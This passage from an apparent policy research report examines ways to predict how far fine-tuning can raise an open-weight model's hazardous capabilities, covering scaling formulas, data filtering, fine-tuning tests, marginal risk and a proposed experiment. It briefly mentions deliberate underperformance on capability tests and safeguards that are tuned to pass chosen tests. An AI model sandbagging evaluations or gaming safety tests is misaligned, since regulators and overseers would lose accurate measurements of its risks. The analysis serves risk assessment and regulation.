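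Researchers can also express a model's capability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. A law could set its threshold in this unit, which would cover an efficient model trained with less compute. But regulators would have to wait for test results, and a developer could deliberately make a model do badly on the tests.

The larger problem for fine-tuning is that the benchmarks Ruan and colleagues used didn't cover hazardous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered and unfiltered data, and the models did about equally well outside dual-use biology, so general factors based on those benchmarks would hardly distinguish them. Ruan and colleagues also didn't study fine-tuning. They predicted the gains from two prompting techniques, which left the weights unchanged.

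### Small fine-tuning runs

Fine-tuning a model a little is a more direct way to find out how it responds. Snell and colleagues used small runs to predict when larger models would acquire a skill that smaller ones lacked. They described a model's score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pre-training loss, B the score it would get without the skill, and A the rate of improvement once the skill appears. E is the loss at which that happens. Fine-tuning on more examples raises E, so weaker models can succeed. They found that

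E = k × (log D)^α + E₀

where D is the amount of fine-tuning data and k, α and E₀ are constants for the task.

To predict when models would succeed without fine-tuning, they fitted the formula to 3-billion-parameter models and then reduced D to the few examples that fit in a prompt. The prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tests. Depending on the test, they could make this prediction using models trained with 1.9 to 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimate, that gives about a year's warning at best.

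The same formula can be used to estimate how much fine-tuning a model needs, by finding the D at which E equals the model's loss. With invented values of 0.1 for k, 1 for α and 1.8 for E₀, and natural logarithms, a model with a loss of 2.26 would begin to succeed after 100 examples, and a weaker one with a loss of 2.49 after 1,000. That many examples would only get the models to do better than guessing, and a dangerous level of skill could require far more.

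The constants also depend on the pre-training data. A second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different text, acquired general knowledge at a higher loss than the first, even when Snell and colleagues measured the loss of both on the same text. They warn that the method may not work for distilled models or for tasks that combine many skills, which could include long cyber operations.

Later work has predicted fine-tuning results with less compute, but mostly for a narrower purpose. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combined a short trial run with a description of the dataset to predict the outcome of full fine-tuning. Across more than 1,300 runs, this method consistently predicted results better than extrapolating from the early part of a run. All the runs used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the study shows how to compare datasets and settings, but not models.

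*A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) covers several model families and divides tasks into three groups by how predictable they are. It assigned tasks to these groups only after the experiments, so a regulator cannot assume that a new hazardous task belongs to the predictable group.

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that the starting checkpoint matters beyond its size. Duan examined eighteen post-training runs from two 1.5-billion-parameter models and recorded which competition mathematics problems they learned to solve. Independent runs from the same model largely improved on the same rarely solved problems. Improvements were much less similar between the two models, with a correlation of only 0.25.

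Measures available before fine-tuning, including a model's initial success rate, explained only 30 per cent of the predictable variation in gains for one model and 24 per cent for the other. Other fine-tuned versions of the same model predicted the gains better. Outsiders usually publish such versions of a popular open-weight model only after its release, so the developer would have to make its own to predict gains before then.

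### Training data and full fine-tuning tests

Knowing what a model was trained on can reveal gaps in subjects that general benchmarks don't cover. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from existing studies that removing a whole field of science or engineering from the training data can create a lasting safeguard, but removing niche topics or examples of simple behaviour, such as toxic language, does not seem to. They also report that published model descriptions often omit how much data the developers filtered, so outsiders can't easily use this predictor.

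Even complete records would not give a reliable forecast. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model can acquire a dangerous skill from text that a filter considers harmless, or whether larger models require stricter filtering because they learn from fewer examples. Cyber attack and defence use much of the same knowledge, which makes it harder to decide what to remove.

With a full fine-tuning test, evaluators can measure the result directly instead of inferring it from the data. Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary for judging the practical risks of an open-weight model. However, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release, and they found no standard procedure. Two recent toolkits offer common tests, but neither covers all the changes an outsider could make, such as merging the model with another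 or compressing it.

Results are also hard to compare, because researchers measure the attacker's effort in tokens, training steps, compute or working time. Testing every combination of training settings and data would cost too much, and Casper and colleagues say nobody yet knows which combinations are necessary. They warn that without common tests, developers might add superficial safeguards that do well only on the tests they choose.

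Thousands of modified models already exist, so testing them all in full is unrealistic. Regulators could use easily measured predictors to choose models for short fine-tuning runs, then reserve full tests for those that improve quickly. Both screening stages can miss hazardous models. If each stage keeps 90 per cent of the hazardous models that reach it, only 81 per cent get the full test.

### Marginal risk

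None of these predictors measures how much harm a release would add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this the marginal risk. They define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technology, such as web search. One can write it as

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it.

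The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on how much it costs to fine-tune, what attackers can already use, and how well society can defend itself. Suppose an attacker could cheaply fine-tune a new model to score 80 on a hazardous task. If an older public model can reach 79 at the same cost, releasing the new one adds little risk. If the best existing alternative reaches only 40, releasing the new model could add a great deal, even though a test of that model alone would give the same result in both cases.

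*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step assessment proposed by Kapoor and colleagues. The steps are to specify the threat, examine the existing risk, examine the existing defences, look for evidence of marginal, or added, risk, consider how hard that risk would be to defend against, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and found that most studies did not clearly assess marginal risk.

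That review dates from February 2024, when open models were much weaker, and it predicted that the risk would change as models and defences developed. It found that evidence was missing, not that the risk was low.

Judging each release by its marginal risk can miss a large cumulative increase. Ten successive models could each raise the best achievable score by two points, taking it from 60 to 80, without any single release seeming important. Regulators would therefore have to compare new models with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest alternative.

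### An experiment that could decide the matter

The hazardous-capability tests lack a comparison that varies only model size and the amount of fine-tuning. To find out whether size, compute or data best predicts the result, researchers would also have to vary the number of pre-training tokens and the data mix separately, again using a harmless subject.

One possible design uses models with 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion, 300 billion and 1 trillion tokens. For every combination there would be three data mixes, containing all the text on the chosen subject, half of it or none. Training each version twice, with different random starting values, would show how much results vary by chance. That makes 54 models. Using 6ND, the total compute is

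6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) × 3 × 2 ≈ 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP

where 14 billion is the sum of the three sizes and 1.4 trillion the sum of the three token counts. At the rental prices used earlier, this would cost just under $1 million.

The design separates the effect of size from that of compute by including models of very different sizes trained with nearly the same compute. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and so does a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. If compute predicts the result of fine-tuning, the two should respond similarly. The design also compares models with the same size and compute but different data mixes.

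The researchers would then fine-tune every model on the chosen subject with five amounts of data, from 100,000 to 1 billion tokens, and try several learning rates for each. With five learning rates, this would add only about $12,000 in computing costs. They would record how many tokens each model needs to reach the same target score, and its best score with up to 1 billion tokens. If a model never reaches the target, they would record "more than 1 billion tokens", because leaving it out would make fine-tuning look easier than it is.

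A simple analysis would fit

log F = a − b log N − c log D + m + error

where F is the number of fine-tuning tokens needed, N the parameter count, D the number of pre-training tokens, and m the effect of the data mix. The researchers could remove each variable in turn and see how much worse the formula predicts F, then do the same for the best score. They should also check whether the effect of the data mix changes with model size, as it did in the medical and protein experiments.

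The share of variation that each variable explains depends on how widely the experiment varies it. Comparing models from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters would make size look more important than comparing a narrower range would. Similarly, removing a subject from the training data completely would make data look more important than removing half of it would. The ranges should therefore resemble the differences among models that developers release.

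The best test would be to use the formula to predict results that the researchers had not used to fit it. They could fit it to the two smaller model sizes, predict the results for the 10-billion-parameter models, and compare its errors with those from predicting by compute alone, by loss, by few-shot scores and by short fine-tuning runs. If compute alone did nearly as well as the others across all the data mixes, the case for a compute threshold would be much stronger. If it did well only when the data mix stayed the same, regulators would need to know what developers had removed from the training data, or require fine-tuning tests. Repeating part of the experiment with larger models and a practical task would show whether the results hold beyond small models and factual recall.
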